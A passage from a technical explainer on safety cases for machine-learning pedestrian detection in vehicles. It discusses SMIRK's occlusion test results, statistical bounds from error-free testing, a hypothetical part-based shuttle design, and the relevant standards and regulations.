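Scoping decisions limit where the rest of the safety case applies. SMIRK assists a human driver, so when the anomaly detector rejects an object, the system does nothing and leaves the braking to the driver. Borg and colleagues considered needless braking especially hard to control because the driver could not counteract it. Engineers of a driverless car could not reuse the argument for leaving the braking to a driver, because nobody would be there to take over.

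AMLAS provides for hidden objects. In one of its examples, engineers check whether their images of 43 road signs cover seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, from 0 to 70%. Few projects could collect images for all 16,856 combinations, but the engineers have to find the gaps and explain why each one is acceptable.

### Partly hidden pedestrians in SMIRK

People behind parked cars are outside SMIRK's scope. Its simulated road contains at most one pedestrian and no other traffic or objects, so nothing can hide the pedestrian from view. The system is also not designed for people sitting or lying on the road, which would exclude the woman in the Cruise crash.

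One data requirement nevertheless specifies "different levels of occlusion". In the tests, "occluded" means that the edge of the image cuts the person off as they enter or leave the camera's view. The tests therefore give some evidence about parts that are out of frame, but none about parts hidden behind another object.

| Pedestrians in the verification images | Missed by the detector | Missed with the anomaly detector on |
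|---|---|---|
| All within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |
| Cut off by the image edge | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |
| Construction worker, all distances | 54 (0.08%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Businesswoman, all distances | 74 (0.11%) | 87 (0.13%) |

The two counts of 165 very probably cover the same images, because a person crossing the road reaches the edge of the image only when close to the car. If so, the detector found everyone within 50 metres who was fully in view and missed 16% of those partly out of view. The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians within 50 metres, and only about 1% of them are partly out of view, so SMIRK passes easily. It would fail if the limit applied to this group separately. Borg and colleagues record this weakness in their log of known errors.

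The anomaly detector causes most of the misses within 50 metres, but without it SMIRK would exceed its limit for false detections. The detector reduces false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but adds 2,762 misses, 2,546 of them involving the construction worker. The pedestrians in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the worker probably looked anomalous. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also continues to reject it, so one wrong rejection can remove a pedestrian for the rest of a run.

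The case also contains an inconsistency that an assessor should catch. The original requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector on, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, which meets only the 3% limit.

In the simulated driving tests, SMIRK began braking as soon as it should have in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. Two still ended in a collision, because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

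### What a test without errors proves

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For OCVE's 1,195 error-free answers in the bird test, the bound is 3/1,195, or about 0.25%. For SMIRK's 25 scenarios, the failure rate could still be as high as 11%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two.

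The rule requires independent trials, and successive frames of the same person behind the same obstacle are not independent. SMIRK's verification data contain about 110 pedestrian images per scripted run. If the errors within a run had a correlation ρ, then m images from that run would be worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 202,712 pedestrian images would be worth about 3,700.

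The right unit to count depends on the claim. This table shows the claims SMIRK's verification data could have supported if the detector had made no errors.

| What counts as one trial | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| An image with a pedestrian | 202,712 | 0.0015% |
| A scripted run | 1,848 | 0.16% |
| A pedestrian figure | 3 | 63% |

The last row is the relevant one for a claim about people in unfamiliar clothing, as the construction worker shows. The runs also follow a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances rather than a random sample of traffic, so even the 0.16% would apply only to the simulator.

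Hawkins and colleagues suggest using the majority result from several frames, but dependence between frames weakens this remedy too. If a detector finds pedestrians in only 80% of frames, a majority vote over five independent frames raises the detection rate to 94%. Voting does not help if a parked van hides the person in all five.

### A hypothetical case for a part-based version

Suppose engineers add a detector for heads, torsos, arms and legs to a system like SMIRK and put it in a driverless shuttle on a street with parked cars. If the visible parts are not enough to determine the class, the decoder passes a set of possible classes to the planner. The top claim might be that, in daylight and below 20 mph, the shuttle slows in time for at least 99% of people who enter its path with at least 30% of their body visible. The claim has to hold separately at each level of occlusion.

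| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detectors find people at every level of occlusion | Real encounters, counted separately by how much is hidden and by what | One level exceeds its limit, even if the average passes |
| The class-part table is correct | Independent review against photographs, including wheelchair users and people in long coats or carrying children | A real person whose visible parts rule out "pedestrian" |
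| The person detector and part detector rarely miss the same person | A direct count of people whom both miss, in darkness, rain and crowds | Shared misses exceed the limit in any of these conditions |
| Unseen parts never count as absent | Tests that cover each part in turn, plus real occlusion | "Pedestrian" drops out of the set because a part is covered |
| Monitoring detects when the case no longer applies | Records of near misses, lost tracks and levels of occlusion on the route | Conditions move outside the tested range without an alert |

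The third row requires a direct count because the two detectors' misses can have a common cause. The covering tests in the fourth row should also include people with only their legs or only their head visible.

Monitoring has to cover people who disappear from view. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a system can ignore a missed detection of a known pedestrian for a few frames, since people do not vanish. The shuttle would have to allow for a hidden pedestrian for much longer, because someone may stay behind a parked van.

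To combine the sub-claims, the engineers could divide the permitted 1% among three ways to fail:

- Both detectors miss the person: 0.5%.
- The decoder wrongly rules out "pedestrian": 0.2%.
- The shuttle does not slow in time although "pedestrian" is still possible: 0.3%.

The chance that at least one of these happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances, even if they have a common cause. By the 3/n rule, the three limits need 600, 1,500 and 1,000 error-free encounters. But each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all three, the engineers need to use about 4.1/n instead of 3/n, which raises the numbers to about 820, 2,050 and 1,370.

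The same encounters can be used for all three tests, so about 2,050 would be enough for one level of occlusion. Testing the top claim directly would take only 300, but the three tests also show which component failed. A separate guarantee for a protected group, such as wheelchair users, would need its own examples.

A safety argument can also lack a necessary premise without anyone noticing. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, examined a system that enlarges each detected box so that it covers the whole pedestrian. Their first argument had two premises: the enlarged boxes cover all the labels in the training data, and the training data are representative of the road. When they translated it into formal logic, they found that the conclusion did not follow even if both premises were certain, because the argument also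 needed to state that the labels enclose the actual pedestrians.

Their example covers only pedestrians in full view. When parts are hidden, the missing premise would be harder to satisfy, because an annotator may guess where a covered leg is. The shuttle's case therefore also needs a claim that the labels distinguish visible parts from guessed ones.

### Do parts make verification easier?

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*, Schwalbe and Schmid (2019) argue that human-readable concepts inside a neural network should let engineers write requirements in terms of those concepts and split the network into simpler modules. ISO 26262 is the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics and software.

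Salay and Czarnecki (2018) provide some support for this in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They calculated what share of the standard's recommended methods remains usable when a component lacks a full specification or people cannot interpret it, giving more weight to methods that the standard recommends more strongly.

| Component | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
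|---|---|---|
| No specification, but interpretable | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

Interpretability therefore matters most for verification, which includes inspections and walkthroughs. The earlier table of four two-wheelers allows only 108 combinations of readings, counting "unseen" as a reading, so an engineer can check the part-based decoder's output for every one.

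That check would show that the decoder follows the table, but not that a reported saddle is a saddle. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. A rule that defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head depends on concepts that are as hard to specify as "pedestrian". They also point out that such a rule can identify some pedestrians but cannot exclude anyone, because a person in a wheelchair, or one whose head is hidden, may not match it. Where possible, they would replace the requirement with one that engineers can specify fully, such as detecting every obstacle within 10 metres.

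Concepts have little experimental support. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, tried to locate digits using the internal features of a traffic-sign classifier. For the digit 3, their best method's average overlap with the true location was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. A formal proof about the network's "3" would therefore establish little about where the 3 is on the sign. They also found that the system needed the whole digit in view, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look alike. They left pedestrian detection to future work.

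Splitting a system also creates new boundaries to test. Adler and Klaes describe modular assurance cases, in which each supplier states what its component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For example, a part reader's case might assume accurately placed crops, which the part detector's case would have to guarantee. If the manufacturer replaces the detector, the reader may need new tests even if it hasn't changed, as the test of OCVE's readers with perfect outlines showed.

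Parts therefore make the decoder easier to verify and errors easier to trace, but they do not reduce the total evidence needed. Added components can also have drawbacks. SMIRK's anomaly detector solved one problem but created another, which was visible only in separate figures for each pedestrian.

### What official rules ask for

None of the main standards and rules for these systems requires a part-based classifier or accepts a part-based design as evidence of safety in itself.

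ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned, such as when a detector struggles to recognize half-hidden people. Borg and colleagues describe a process in which engineers test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and modify the system if the remaining risk is unreasonable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including its data and the safety argument. Under both documents, a part check can contribute to the safety case if the developer has evidence that it reduces a particular risk.

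In one test in the US braking rule FMVSS 127, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles that hide parts of its body, and the car must stop without hitting it. The test measures only what the car does, so a part detector improves the result only if it helps the car brake in time. Passing is also weak evidence of a low failure rate, because five successes in five independent runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

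NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. An industry association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so developers should confirm the current deadline.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software. The guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that manufacturers describe their data, report performance for relevant subgroups and plan how to monitor the device in use. The developer of a fetal ultrasound checker could follow this advice by reporting separate results for visible, hidden and truly absent structures.

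Meeting these rules does not settle how much evidence is enough. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) write in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that assurance for autonomous AI systems still falls short of assurance for conventional safety-critical systems.
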